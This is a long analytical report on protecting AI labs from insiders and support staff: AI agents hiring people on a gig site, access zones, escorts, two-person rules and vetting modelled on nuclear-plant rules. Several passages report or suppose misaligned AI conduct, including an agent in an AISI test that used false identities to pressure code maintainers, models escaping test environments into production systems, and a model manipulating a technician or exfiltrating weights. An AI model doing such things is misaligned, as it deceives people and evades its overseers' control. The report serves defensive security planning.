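*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) analysed the 303 job postings publicly visible on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the site opened. The median pay was $25. Almost a third of the postings (99) came through software connections rather than the ordinary web pages. One account that used such a connection posted 20 jobs at a median interval of 28 seconds. This strongly suggests automation, but it doesn't prove that a model decided what to post, because a person could have written the jobs and let a program upload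 them.

A few of the postings looked like things an attacker might want done around a lab:

- An account called "Clawdia" wanted an item delivered to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time.
- One posting asked a worker to track down a named individual in San Francisco and make contact in person.
- An automated system posted seven jobs for people to phone an organisation, a public library, and send back structured answers.

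If the calls had gone to a lab's reception desk, the workers could have unknowingly helped with social engineering. They also couldn't tell who they were working for. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every account that used a software connection.

The site attracted many applicants but got little work done. The median posting had 29 applications, and a request for help with one-time passwords, the short codes that protect logins, attracted 79 at a price of $60. But Mehta and Deshkumar calculated that workers had filled only 0.8% of the 12,049 places on offer, though another count in their paper implies 2.4%. Only 14 postings required anyone to be there in person. When one of the researchers tried a small online task, the poster never accepted the application or paid. All of this is from the site's first two weeks, nearly ten months ago, and the site may work better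 now.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent that hires people gains every physical ability a person has, including driving, moving objects and meeting others face to face. It also warns that responsibility becomes diffuse, because the worker takes instructions from an agent that may be acting for someone else. Police already face this problem with errands arranged over Telegram.

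A stranger hired this way, however, would not have a lab badge. They could photograph an entrance or pose as a repair technician, as some of Dimkov's students did, but would still have to get past a guard. Hiring someone who already has a badge would be harder. Goren asked for about $7,000, which is 280 times the site's median price, and a public advertisement for people who clean a particular building would be conspicuous. Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple screening rules would have caught 51 abusive postings with one false alarm, but they note that a careful poster could reword a request to avoid the rules.

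An AI system may not need money. The agent in the AISI test relied on false identities and invented support from other users. Its targets were software maintainers, who refused, but they regularly review code from strangers and have reasons to distrust it. A night guard who gets a polite message from someone claiming to be a locked-out engineer is in a weaker position. Most of the unwarned employees in Bullée's experiment gave a stranger their office key. The stranger asked in person, so the result may not apply to messages, but people who mistake an agent for a person have no obvious reason to be less helpful to it.

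### How likely is serious misaligned behaviour now?

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models, including Mythos 5, were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. It also argued that the company was very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment. It concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

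METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

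The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that no conclusions changed. This makes the review's criticism more credible.

For support staff, METR's reason matters more than its verdict. If models are safe mainly because they can't yet carry out a long, covert operation, they will become less safe as they improve, unless the safeguards improve too. Anthropic lists a sudden change in capabilities among the limitations of its argument. The verdict also covers only catastrophic harm. A model that talks a technician into skipping a check so that it can finish a task on time has manipulated someone into breaking a security rule, even though this might do no lasting damage and would hardly affect an estimate of catastrophic risk.

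### Would an AI system need people at all?

A sceptic would say that a misaligned model has easier options than befriending a guard, because these models are best at working with software and a guard might report them to the police. The other incidents of 2026 support this view. OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into production systems, and Anthropic's got into outside organisations through an internet connection left open by mistake. According to The Record, AISI pointed out that neither set of incidents involved deceiving people. Martin and Mercer also note that AI systems still have little ability to act directly on physical objects, so they would lose most of the benefit of a cleaner's access.

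This argument is convincing about what a model would try first, but less so about what it would do when the technical routes fail. In the AISI case, the agent had an open internet connection and considerable hacking skill, yet its main strategy was still to try to influence the people who could approve its code. The faulty instructions in some runs may explain this, because an agent that finds no permitted solution has more reason to try one that isn't permitted. A lab that fixes its digital weaknesses could therefore make its staff a more attractive target for both models and human attackers.

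Digital and human routes also overlap in some jobs. A help-desk agent can give an attacker digital access by resetting a password, and persuading an agent to do so may take less effort than finding a new flaw in the login system.

For now, labs have more reason to worry about people who use AI than about AI agents that recruit people. Human attackers already have motives, money and the patience to try again, and they have bribed or recruited support workers in several documented cases. For an AI agent to recruit someone unprompted, every step would have to work, and only some of those steps have happened, mostly in tests with the protections off. That could change first in data centres with no connection to outside networks, where the technician who comes in to replace a failed drive might be a model's only way out.

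## How can access control reduce what any one worker can do?

A lab can't be certain that every guard, cleaner and help-desk agent will refuse a bribe and see through a false story, but it can limit what any of them could give away. The expected damage from one worker is roughly the chance that an attacker gets their help, multiplied by the harm the attacker can then do. Vetting and training reduce that chance, and access control reduces the harm, whether the worker is malicious, frightened, deceived or careless. For example, a cleaner whose badge doesn't open the server hall can't use it to let an attacker in.

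Limiting access to fewer people still leaves a substantial chance that one of them is untrustworthy. For SL3, RAND's 2024 report allows up to 50 people to work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 to copy them. If each person is 98% likely to be trustworthy, as in Nevo's figure, cutting the group from 50 people to 20 lowers the chance of including at least one untrustworthy person from 64% to 33%. So a lab also has to make sure that one untrustworthy person can't compromise the weights alone.

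### Zones and badges

Secure sites usually put their most sensitive rooms inside several layers of locked space. The US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos does this and tailors its inspections to each type of area (LANL, 2026). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft that security engineers from leading labs helped to develop, applies the idea to AI labs. It requires systems that can reach protected models or secrets to be in "Red Zones", and its "Black Zones" have no network path to that material.

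Zones limit support staff's access mainly by letting much of their work move outside the sensitive areas. If the canteen, reception desk and supplier meeting rooms are all in a Black Zone, caterers never need a badge for a Red Zone. Moving a coffee machine into the corridor could take the person who services it each day off the access list.

A lab can also limit when a badge works. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend giving system administrators special rights only for a specific task, after which the rights lapse automatically. Similarly, a technician's badge could open a plant room only during a booked repair. If a cleaner's badge works only from 7 to 10 p.m., a thief can't use it at 3 a.m., but the cleaner can still misuse it during the shift.

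A badge reader also doesn't verify who is holding the badge. A colleague allegedly scanned Linwei Ding's badge to make him appear to be at work in the United States while he was in China. Thiergart and colleagues want a mantrap at every entrance to a Red Zone. A mantrap is a small space between two interlocking doors, with sensors to stop a second person from slipping through and more than one identity check. If one of those checks had been a fingerprint scan, a colleague couldn't have signed Ding in. A mantrap built for one person is too small for a cleaning trolley or a server rack, so the site also needs a goods entrance with equally strong checks.

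### Escorts and the American rules for them

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for federal agencies that many companies also use. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *MA-5 Maintenance Personnel* explains that the catalogue's physical-access rules cover cleaners and building-maintenance workers who enter a protected area, while its maintenance rules cover people who repair the computers.

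The maintenance rules require an organisation to check that anyone who repairs a system unescorted has authorisation, and to name supervisors for everyone else. In the version published by FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, the supervisors also need authorisation and enough technical competence to follow the work. A stricter option, which Cloudaware's *MA-5(1) Maintenance Personnel* reproduces, also requires the escort to be fully cleared. NIST adds that before an uncleared worker starts, the organisation should wipe the machine's memory and remove or disconnect its storage. This is probably more useful than the escort, because it protects the data even when the escort looks away.

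The competence requirement matters because an escort who can't tell a routine repair from sabotage can't stop the sabotage. For non-IT work near the machines, such as repairing the air conditioning, myctrl.tools' *MNT-06.2 Non-System Related Maintenance* requires anyone who works unescorted to be authorised. According to grokify's *MA*, NIST also recommends a written record of each repair, with the date and time, the work done, the names of the workers and their escort, and any parts removed or replaced. The recommendation also covers the servicing of printers and copiers.

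A policy of escorting all visitors may not cover contract cleaners. Under an earlier version of NIST's guidance, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *PE-07 Visitor Control*, contractors with permanent credentials don't count as visitors, so the policy wouldn't apply to a cleaner with a permanent badge.

Under NIST's separate rules for outside firms, an organisation should put its security requirements in writing and have the firms report when someone with a badge or login leaves or changes jobs. Main contractors should also pass the requirements on to their subcontractors, such as a firm that a cleaning company hires for the night shift.

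However, NIST leaves many decisions to the organisation. An organisation that restricts unescorted access to a facility can choose from several NIST criteria, including clearance for all the information in the system or a rule the organisation writes itself. A lab that wrote its own rule could allow an entire night crew to be authorised on one form.

Facilities for classified information are stricter. The US intelligence community's standard for them, ICD 705, covers walls, alarms, soundproofing and shielding against stray radio signals. Thiergart and colleagues base their Red Zones on it, but replace government clearance with their own top level of vetting. Only people at that level may enter unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and people at the second-highest level, needs a continuous escort from the top level and a log of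 everything they do. Read literally, this means that a one-hour repair by an outside technician takes up three hours of people's time. (The draft calls the top level "custodial", meaning custody of the weights. NIST uses the same word for cleaners, who would almost never qualify.)

RAND's 2024 report rules out third-party access to the protected area around the weights from SL4 upwards, even with an escort. A lab that followed this rule would have to employ its own technicians and cleaners for that area, or have authorised staff do the cleaning. Unlike escorting, a ban doesn't depend on anyone paying attention, but it would be hard to follow when a cooling system fails and only the manufacturer's engineer can fix it.

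### Requiring two people

A two-person rule prevents anyone from doing a sensitive task alone. It can apply to opening a door, running a command or approving a password reset. NIST calls this dual authorisation and suggests rotating the duty, because two people who always work together have more opportunity to collude.

The earlier formula for recruitment, *a* ÷ (*a* + *r*), shows how much the rule could help. If the attacker needs two accomplices instead of one, both must accept before anyone reports, so

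probability of success = (*a* ÷ (*a* + *r*))²

If 2% of workers would accept and 2% would report, the attacker's chance of success falls from 50% to 25%. If 18% would report instead, it falls from 10% to 1%. So the rule cuts the attacker's chances by a much larger proportion at a lab where more workers report strange offers.

These figures assume that each worker decides independently. In the Coinbase case, the customers' lawyers allege that corrupt agents recruited colleagues, whom a friend could presumably persuade more easily than a stranger could. The rule is also weaker against deception, since a good story may fool both people. And it achieves nothing if one of them approves whatever the other asks, as workers may be tempted to do when tired after a long shift.

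### RAND's measures by level

The table lists the main measures in RAND's two reports that limit what someone inside a building can see, touch or remove. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, and the measures for insights apply in addition to those for weights.

| Level | To protect weights (2024) | To protect insights (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Screens that lock after about a minute | No physical measures |
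| 2 | Guards, cameras, logged visitors, shredding | Secure disposal of old devices; sensitive research shared only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints before the servers; hourly checks for intruders; monthly sweeps for hidden devices; USB ports blocked for unapproved devices | Clear desks and whiteboards; no removable drives; spot checks on staff; screens hidden from windows |
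| 4 | No digital devices near the weights; no third parties in the protected area; further approval for anyone entering alone or in a pair | Two people for the most sensitive insights; bag and body checks on leaving; no personal devices; tamper sensors on server racks |
| 5 | Nobody alone with the system, even with authorisation; weekly inspection of devices; armed guards | Rooms built to the classified-facility standard; no discussion of insights outside approved areas |

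These are benchmarks for judging a whole security system, and RAND warns against using them as a checklist. A lab at level 2 can adopt the cheaper measures from level 3 immediately. Clearing whiteboards, for example, costs almost nothing and protects the insights an untrained person could most easily photograph.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues detail the 2026 measures in an appendix that mentions contractors only once, in the procedures for people who leave, and never mentions cleaners. Many of its personnel measures cover people "with access to algorithmic insights". The spot checks, for instance, are for staff who officially work with this material, so they could easily leave out a cleaner who sees it every night on a whiteboard. The exit checks are for "employees and visitors", and a contract cleaner with a permanent badge might count as neither.

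RAND probably didn't intend to exempt cleaners from a bag check. The 2026 measures also build on the 2024 ones, which from level 3 up require any supplier whose employees could reach sensitive material to match the lab's own security. But that requirement applies to the supplier as a company, so a lab that copied the appendix into its own policy would have to add rules on what an individual cleaner may do in a particular room.

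### A cleaner's evening round

In this example, a contract cleaner works alone on one research floor from 7 to 10 p.m. The lab has ordinary office security and hasn't thought much about cleaners. The table lists the stops on the cleaner's round in order, with a cheap fix for the main exposure at each.

| Stop | What is exposed | Cheapest control | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift lobby | Every floor, if the badge opens them all | A badge for this floor and these hours | This floor, and anyone who borrows the badge during the shift |
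| Desks | Lit screens and handwritten notes | Automatic screen locks; notes in a locked drawer | Cables and keyboards that someone could swap |
| Meeting rooms | Diagrams on whiteboards | The last user wipes the board | Places to hide a recorder |
| Printer | Uncollected pages | Printing only when the owner is at the machine | The printer's internal storage |
| Waste bins | Drafts and printed results | Locked bins for shredding | Paper in the wrong bin |
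| Secret project room | Prototypes and plans on the walls | No access for the cleaner; the team leaves its rubbish outside | Whatever someone can see or hear from the corridor |
| Network cupboard | Switches and spare ports | Off the cleaning round; a technician cleans it | A door that someone forgets to lock |
| Way out | Drives or papers in a rubbish bag | A bag check for everyone | Photographs, if phones are allowed, and memory |

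Most of these controls cost little, and several don't require the cleaner to do anything. With them in place, the cleaner can read far less. The most serious remaining danger is that the cleaner could attach a device and leave it behind, since three hours alone is plenty of time to do so.

Blocking USB ports only partly solves this. The recorder that OpenAI found was in the USB port of a television, which a rule about laptops might not cover. A port that software has disabled may still supply power, which could be all a recorder needs. The software may also not detect a keylogger fitted between an approved keyboard and its computer. Starting at level 2, RAND's 2024 report requires a physical security key for access to the weights and other sensitive systems. With that key required, a keylogger would still record everything the researcher typed, including the password, but the thief couldn't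 log in with the password alone.

Tamper seals cost little and are visibly damaged when someone opens the casing of a television or conference equipment. They help only if somebody checks them, and a technician who breaks one during a legitimate repair has to record it and fit a new one.

Regular sweeps limit how long a hidden device can stay in place. Suppose, to use a made-up figure, that RAND's monthly sweep has an 80% chance of finding a recorder. If someone planted one on a random day, the next sweep would come 15 days later on average, but the recorder would last about 22 days on average because some sweeps would miss it. A weekly sweep of the same quality would cut this to about five days. However, an insider who knows the schedule can remove the device the evening before a sweep, and a physical sweep wouldn't have found the Sumitomo keylogger, which was software.

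The lab could instead clean its most sensitive meeting rooms during the day, with someone who uses the room present. Cleaners might then see live screens or overhear conversations, so the team should clear the room first and leave one person behind. Supervising ten rooms at ten minutes each would take an hour and 40 minutes of staff time a day. Escorting the cleaner through the whole evening round would take three hours, mostly in places where other controls have already removed the main exposure.

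### Repairs in the data centre

Data-centre technicians are harder to restrict because their job is to open the machines. A lab can encrypt the drives so that a stolen one is unreadable without the key. It can also destroy failed drives on site and record each serial number. This would make it harder for a misaligned model to smuggle data out on a drive that a technician takes away.

Network technicians could try to copy the weights over a cable. For SL4 and above, RAND's 2024 report recommends hardware that limits how much data can leave the protected area, for example to 5% of the size of the weights per year. At that rate, copying a whole model would take 20 years. Because a compressed or partial copy might still be useful, the report advises labs to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. Copying a tenth of the data would take only two years, so the lab should base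 its limit on the smaller size.

A hardware limit of this kind reduces how much the lab has to trust everyone who works on the network, including its own engineers. It doesn't protect algorithmic insights, many of which could be sent over the slowest connection in a fraction of a second.

### Checking callers at the help desk

A help-desk agent can't reliably recognise a caller by voice, especially now that software can clone voices. Personal details are also a poor test, because attackers can buy or steal them. Hanging up and calling back on a number already in the staff directory is more reliable. For accounts with access to sensitive systems, the lab could require the person to show identification at a security desk.

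These checks work best when the agent can't skip them. If the software won't reset a senior researcher's login without a second approval, an impostor gains nothing by making the first agent feel sorry for them. A delay also helps. RAND's 2024 report recommends at least 24 hours between proposing and approving changes to the code that controls access to the weights, so that several people have time to object. A lab could delay resets in the same way and alert the account's owner on their other devices in the meantime. However, a researcher who loses a security key while travelling may then be unable to work for a day.

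At SL5, RAND removes the help desk from the most sensitive decisions. Nobody can recover a lost key to the weights. This protects help desk agents as well as the weights, since an attacker has no reason to deceive or threaten someone who can't help. But losing a key could mean permanently losing that copy of the model.

A lab can also limit how much an impostor learns from one successful impersonation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a researcher who wants to know how a valuable training method depends on the data. At a lab with no internal barriers, a colleague pastes the entire method into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, she asks her manager, who asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. This process is slower, but an impostor who gets into her account finds only the summary. OpenAI's shared code repository, as former employees described it, was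 closer to the lab with no internal barriers.

### What labs are reported to do

Some labs have started to divide up their offices. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation that cited a person familiar with each company's plans. OpenAI reportedly walls off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

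These measures let fewer colleagues walk in, but how well they protect against an attacker who uses support staff depends on who else has a badge. Keeping vice-presidents out of Meta's building would achieve much less if every facilities worker on the site could open the door. A tent stops a passing caterer from reading a screen, but it may do little to block sound. Separate meeting areas need locks as well as rules, since prosecutors say Alfozan went into a conference room he was not authorised to enter.

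Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. According to Constantin, it has also hired people with US intelligence backgrounds to monitor its employees. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic warns that people have sought jobs there under false identities, and that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. Such a filing discloses risks to investors without committing the company to preventing them. These statements are too general for outsiders to tell whether the controls cover the night cleaners.

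Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for contributing to the SL5 draft, but note that contributors may not endorse all of it. The labs' security leaders therefore probably know about the proposed escort rules, though this doesn't show that either company follows them.

### Costs and failures

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 1 and 2 to cause little disruption and level 3 to bring noticeable restrictions. Levels 4 and 5 are likely to change how the whole organisation works. Some facilities can accept this more easily than others. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes SL5 buildings for running finished models, but recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Restricted physical access is one reason, along with limited connectivity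 and software that operators can't easily change.

Changes to a building are also slow. A lab can change a badge timetable in an afternoon, but it can't add shielded rooms and secure entrances to an existing building at short notice. Thiergart's task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, but a lab that rents an ordinary office now may be choosing its security for several years.

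People often work around controls that get in their way. Someone with a heavy trolley props a door open, or a busy team lends a technician a badge. If each of 20 doors on a site is left open once a week, the guards get about 1,000 alarms a year. Nearly all of them are harmless, so the guards may stop hurrying to check them. A wider door or a better place to store the trolley might help more than another warning.

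Guards can arrive too late even when they respond promptly to an alarm, because photographing a whiteboard takes seconds. Oracle's data-centre requirements set a target of 15 minutes for a guard to reach an alarmed door. The classified-facility standard also allows 15 minutes when the material is in approved safes, but only five when it is out in the open. Alarms are therefore useful mainly against slower attacks. Wiping whiteboards prevents an intruder from photographing what was on them.

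Companies may also delete records before anyone needs them. Oracle keeps access logs for at least three months and camera footage for at least 90 days. Those periods would have covered the three or four weeks between the gang's visits to Sumitomo Mitsui, but perhaps not the start of the Coinbase thefts, which allegedly began about four months before the first known discovery.

An escort's failure is harder to notice than a door's. Watching someone clean or replace parts for hours is dull, and an escort who also has other work will probably look at a phone or laptop. One escort also can't follow two technicians who go to different aisles. An attacker can recruit an escort, as the Sumitomo gang recruited the security supervisor, which is one reason to use two escorts.

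Two-person rules can be dangerous in an emergency. NIST advises organisations to consider the risk where safety depends on an immediate response, as in a fire or a chemical leak. A lab needs an override for such cases that sets off an alarm, and it needs to review each use afterwards so that the override doesn't become the normal way in.

A lab can test how often escorts miss something. RAND's 2024 report already recommends that labs at SL3 and above run authorised break-in attempts on their buildings. As part of these tests, the lab could have technicians plug a harmless device into a server during escorted repairs and count how often the escorts notice.

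## What does vetting detect, and what does it miss?

Escorting every cleaner, guard and technician would take too much of other people's time, so some support staff will work unescorted. Vetting helps a lab decide which ones. It works best against someone who is hiding something at the time of the check, such as a false name or a recent conviction for theft. It works much less well against an honest worker who accepts a bribe two years later, and hardly at all against one who is tricked by a false story.

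### What each check can find

| Check | What it can reveal | Use against later bribery or coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A false name, borrowed documents | Keeps out a planted worker who needs a false identity |
| Right to work | Whether the person may legally do the job | May reveal an immigration problem that a blackmailer could use |
| Work history and references | Invented jobs, dismissals, unexplained gaps | Earlier dishonesty, if a former employer mentions it |
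| Criminal record | Arrests or convictions | Known thefts and frauds, but only by people the police caught |
| Finances | Debts, missed payments, signs of fraud | A possible motive, though most people in debt don't steal |
| Interview or psychological test | Contradictions, grievances, some personality problems | Resentment or outside pressure, if the person lets it show |
| Continuing review | Changes since hiring | Problems that began after the person started work |

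None of these checks measures how easily a stranger could deceive the person being vetted. In Bullée's experiment, most of the employees who had received no warning handed over their office keys. They were ordinary university staff, and there is no obvious reason a criminal-record or credit check would have identified those who complied.

Vetting helps a little more against coercion, because it can turn up a debt or an immigration problem before a blackmailer does. But in the kind of extortion that RAND describes, the attacker creates the leverage only after the worker is hired. A harsh vetting policy can also create leverage. If a cleaner conceals an old conviction because the form says that any conviction means rejection, anyone who finds out can threaten to tell the lab.

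Identity checks have the clearest purpose. Anthropic's stock-market filing, as Constantin quotes it, describes the company as a continuing target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". A careful check of documents, fingerprints and past employers has a good chance of exposing such a person, but is very unlikely to catch a spy who applies under their real name with a genuine, clean history.

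Somebody also has to check support staff's identity at the door. A cleaning company might vet one person and then send an unvetted relative to cover a shift.

### The American rule for nuclear power plants

The most detailed public model for vetting is the US rule on who may work unescorted at a nuclear power plant, *§ 73.56 Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* in the Code of Federal Regulations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put more emphasis on these workers' trustworthiness after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It warned plants twice within a month and later ordered them to tighten access. Plants had until 31 March 2010 to implement the current rule.

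The rule covers anyone the plant's operator wants to let into the protected area alone, whatever their job or employer, so a contract cleaner and a reactor engineer must pass the same basic checks. It also covers guards, alarm operators and anyone who could affect the plant's safety electronically, even from another city. A contractor can run parts of the vetting process, but only the operator can grant unescorted access.

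An application goes through these steps:

1. **Consent.** The applicant signs a consent form and learns that they can see the information collected about them and correct it. They can withdraw at any time, which ends the application.
2. **Identity.** The operator confirms the person's social security number, the immigration status of foreign nationals, and whether fingerprint results match the claimed identity.
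3. **Work history.** The check covers three years. The operator contacts every employer from the past year and, for the two years before that, the one where the person claims to have worked longest in each month. If an employer doesn't answer within three working days, the operator has to find another source. It also asks what the person did while unemployed.
4. **Credit, character and criminal record.** The operator examines the full credit history and the entire criminal history. It also takes up references, but not from close family or anyone in the applicant's household.
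5. **Psychological assessment.** The applicant takes a standard test. A psychologist or psychiatrist sets the thresholds in advance and interviews anyone whose scores suggest a problem, as well as everyone applying for the most critical jobs.
6. **Training.** The applicant learns to recognise worrying behaviour in colleagues and has to pass an exam on it.
7. **Decision.** A reviewing official weighs the whole file. The official can't approve anyone until all the information is in, but can refuse as soon as something disqualifying turns up.

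A related rule, which FindLaw reproduces, exempts some visitors from fingerprinting, including the regulator's staff on official business and people responding to an emergency at the site. Some newer reactors can follow a separate access rule, *§ 73.120 Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*, in the Code of Federal Regulations.

Someone who fails can learn why, add information and ask for an impartial internal review, but has to stay out in the meantime. No other plant covered by the rule may let them into a protected area, even with an escort, unless they complete the full initial process there. This stops a rejected applicant from simply trying the next plant, but it also lets one official's mistake shut an innocent contractor out of a whole industry.

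### What happens after someone gets in

Approval at a nuclear plant lasts only as long as the person stays under observation. Everyone with unescorted access has to report worrying behaviour by others, and repeat the training or retake the exam about once a year. They also have to report their own arrests and criminal charges promptly, and the reviewing official reconsiders their access on the day the report arrives. A supervisor reviews each person every year, with an interview if the supervisor doesn't see them often enough to have an informed opinion. The interview would matter for night cleaners, whose managers may rarely visit the site.

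The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks within five years. It repeats those checks within three years, and the psychological assessment within five, for some staff, including armed guards, people who search for weapons and explosives, and administrators of the plant's networks. A lab that copied this approach would recheck its guards and network technicians more often than most of its researchers.

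At least every 31 days, managers must also re-approve the list of people allowed into each vital area, where the most safety-critical equipment is, and keep only those who still need to go there. This form of least privilege would be useful at an AI lab even without background checks, because contractors change staff often and forget to return badges.

The rule would have helped in some of the earlier cases. A full criminal history would have revealed the four prison terms of Goren, the Israeli defence minister's cleaner, and a credit check might have shown his debts. O'Donoghue, the Sumitomo security supervisor, would probably have passed these checks, but at a nuclear plant, the colleagues who asked him about the strangers in the building would have been required to tell a manager or the reviewing official.

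Jens F., who sent the German parliament's floor plans to the Russian embassy, had worked for the Stasi more than 25 years earlier. A three-year work history check would have missed this unless the operator also asked about it directly.

Periodic checks are too infrequent to catch most bribery. The thefts at Coinbase allegedly went on for about four months before the first known discovery. A check repeated every five years has about a 7% chance of falling within any given four-month period. An annual review has about a 33% chance, and the reviewer would still have to notice something. Even a well-timed credit report might not help, since a worker who uses bribes to pay off debts will look more reliable than before.

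It is hard to know how much safer vetting makes nuclear plants, because nobody finds out what refused applicants would have done. A plant that has never employed a saboteur may have good vetting, or no saboteur may have applied.

### How well does a criminal record predict an insider?

We can't tell from the known insider cases what vetting detects or misses. The four compared earlier are too few, and the public accounts don't mention whether Jens F. or the Coinbase agents had criminal records.

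Even a larger collection of cases would not by itself show how well convictions predict theft. If a company rejects everyone who has a conviction, all the insiders who later steal from it will have had clean records when it hired them. At a company without such a policy, a researcher would also need to know how many of the honest workers had convictions. If 20% of both groups had one, a conviction would not help predict who will steal.

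A lab needs to know how much a record raises the risk that a worker is dishonest. Suppose that 200 of a lab's 2,000 support workers have a record, and that two of the 2,000 will turn out to be dishonest. If a record doubles the risk, the expected number of dishonest workers among the 200 is 0.36. Replacing all 200 with people who have no record would reduce the expected total by only 9%, from 2 to about 1.8, because some of the replacements might be dishonest too.

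If a record made someone ten times as likely to be dishonest, the same policy would cut the expected number to about 1.05, and the case for it would be much stronger. Far too few cases are known at AI labs to tell which assumption is closer to the truth. How much a record matters probably also depends on the offence. A recent conviction for selling an employer's data is far more relevant to a help-desk job than one for drunk driving.

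The age of a conviction also matters, because people generally become less likely to reoffend the longer they go without a new offence. A ban on anyone who has ever been convicted therefore excludes many people who are no longer unusually risky. The nuclear rule considers convictions of any age but doesn't automatically bar people who have one. The official looks at the person's entire history and judges whether it affects their reliability now. This allows sensible exceptions, but two officials might treat the same record differently. Anti-discrimination law can also restrict how an employer uses criminal records.

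### Why most flagged workers are harmless

Serious insider threats are rare, so even a fairly good check will mostly flag harmless people. Suppose again that two of 2,000 workers are bad actors, and that a check catches half of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It will flag one bad actor and about 200 harmless people, and miss the other bad actor.

In general, if a share *p* of the workforce are bad actors, and the check flags a share *s* of them and a share *f* of everyone else, then

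share of flagged people who are bad actors = (*s* × *p*) ÷ (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

In this example, a flag raises the probability that a person is a bad actor from one in 1,000 to one in 201, or about 0.5%. That is nowhere near enough to justify dismissing someone. Passing the check is even less informative. One of the 1,799 people who passed is a bad actor, so the lab should trust them only slightly more than before.

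Making the check more sensitive hardly improves these odds, while reducing false alarms improves them a lot.

| Bad actors caught | Harmless people flagged | Total flagged | Share who are bad actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 201 | 0.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 202 | 1% |
| 50% | 1% | 21 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 3 | 33% |

All of these rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure. The nearest real example is the mass dismissal at TaskUs. If the company is right that only two of its employees stole data, fewer than 1% of the 226 people who lost their jobs were guilty.

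False alarms also add up when a lab uses several checks. If it runs seven, each of which wrongly flags 2% of harmless people, and the errors are unrelated, about 13% of harmless applicants would fail at least one. A lab that rejects anyone with a single failure would therefore turn away far more harmless people than any one check would flag. The nuclear rule avoids some of this by having an official judge the file as a whole.

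A second, more careful check of the flagged people can help. Suppose it catches 80% of the bad actors who reach it and wrongly flags only 5% of the others. The number of people flagged would fall from 201 to about 11, though the two checks together would catch only 40% of bad actors. At five hours per person, the second check would take about 1,000 hours.

This works only if the second check uses different information. A poor worker with an old conviction may also have a bad credit score, partly because the conviction made it hard to find a job. If the lab uses the credit score to confirm its suspicion about the conviction, it counts much the same misfortune twice.

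The lab's response to a flag matters as much as the error rate. Asking 200 flagged people for a missing document is a nuisance, but denying work to all of them seriously harms nearly 200 innocent people. The lab could instead give some of them posts on a floor without secret projects while it finishes checking.

### When another company does the checking

A contractor often hires a lab's cleaners and guards, and may pay another company to do the background checks. Both have reasons to hurry. The contractor needs to fill shifts, and a screening company that earns a fixed fee per file makes more money by spending less time on each. If the lab sees only the word "cleared", it can't tell whether someone phoned a reference or made it up.

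The nuclear rule requires the people who collect and process vetting information to pass checks themselves, covering their identity, local criminal history, credit, character and last three years of work. An operator has to audit its whole vetting programme about every 24 months, and any outsourced part that runs off site about every 12. Its contracts must let it inspect contractors and their subcontractors without warning and take away copies of documents. An operator that accepts a contractor's vetting remains responsible for whether it works.

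An AI lab could copy the audits fairly cheaply by repeating the checks on a random sample of files. If a screening company had invented something in 5% of its files, and the repeat check always exposed it, a sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one bad file. If only 1% of files were bad, the chance would drop to about 39%, and the lab would need a larger sample. The auditors should call former employers directly and choose the files themselves, since a contractor that knows which files they want can fix them beforehand.

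Vetting files are also valuable to attackers because they can list a person's debts, arrests and psychological problems, which could be used to recruit or blackmail that person. The hackers who broke into the US government's personnel agency took records of this kind. The nuclear rule requires contractors to keep such records confidential and store them securely. Collecting more information than a lab needs increases the harm from a breach and may not improve the lab's vetting decisions.

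### What the law requires of AI labs

AI labs have no rule comparable to the nuclear one. The closest is the security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, the code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have or might get access to sensitive parts of a provider's systems. It also calls for limiting entry to data centres and other sensitive workplaces to people who need to be there, and regularly inspecting these sites for unauthorised people and devices.

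The code rightly includes contractors explicitly, but it leaves a lot open about which of them need checks. The checks are mainly meant to protect model weights, so a data-centre technician who can reach the servers would fairly clearly need a check. A cleaner on a research floor probably would not, even if the whiteboards there showed valuable algorithmic insights.

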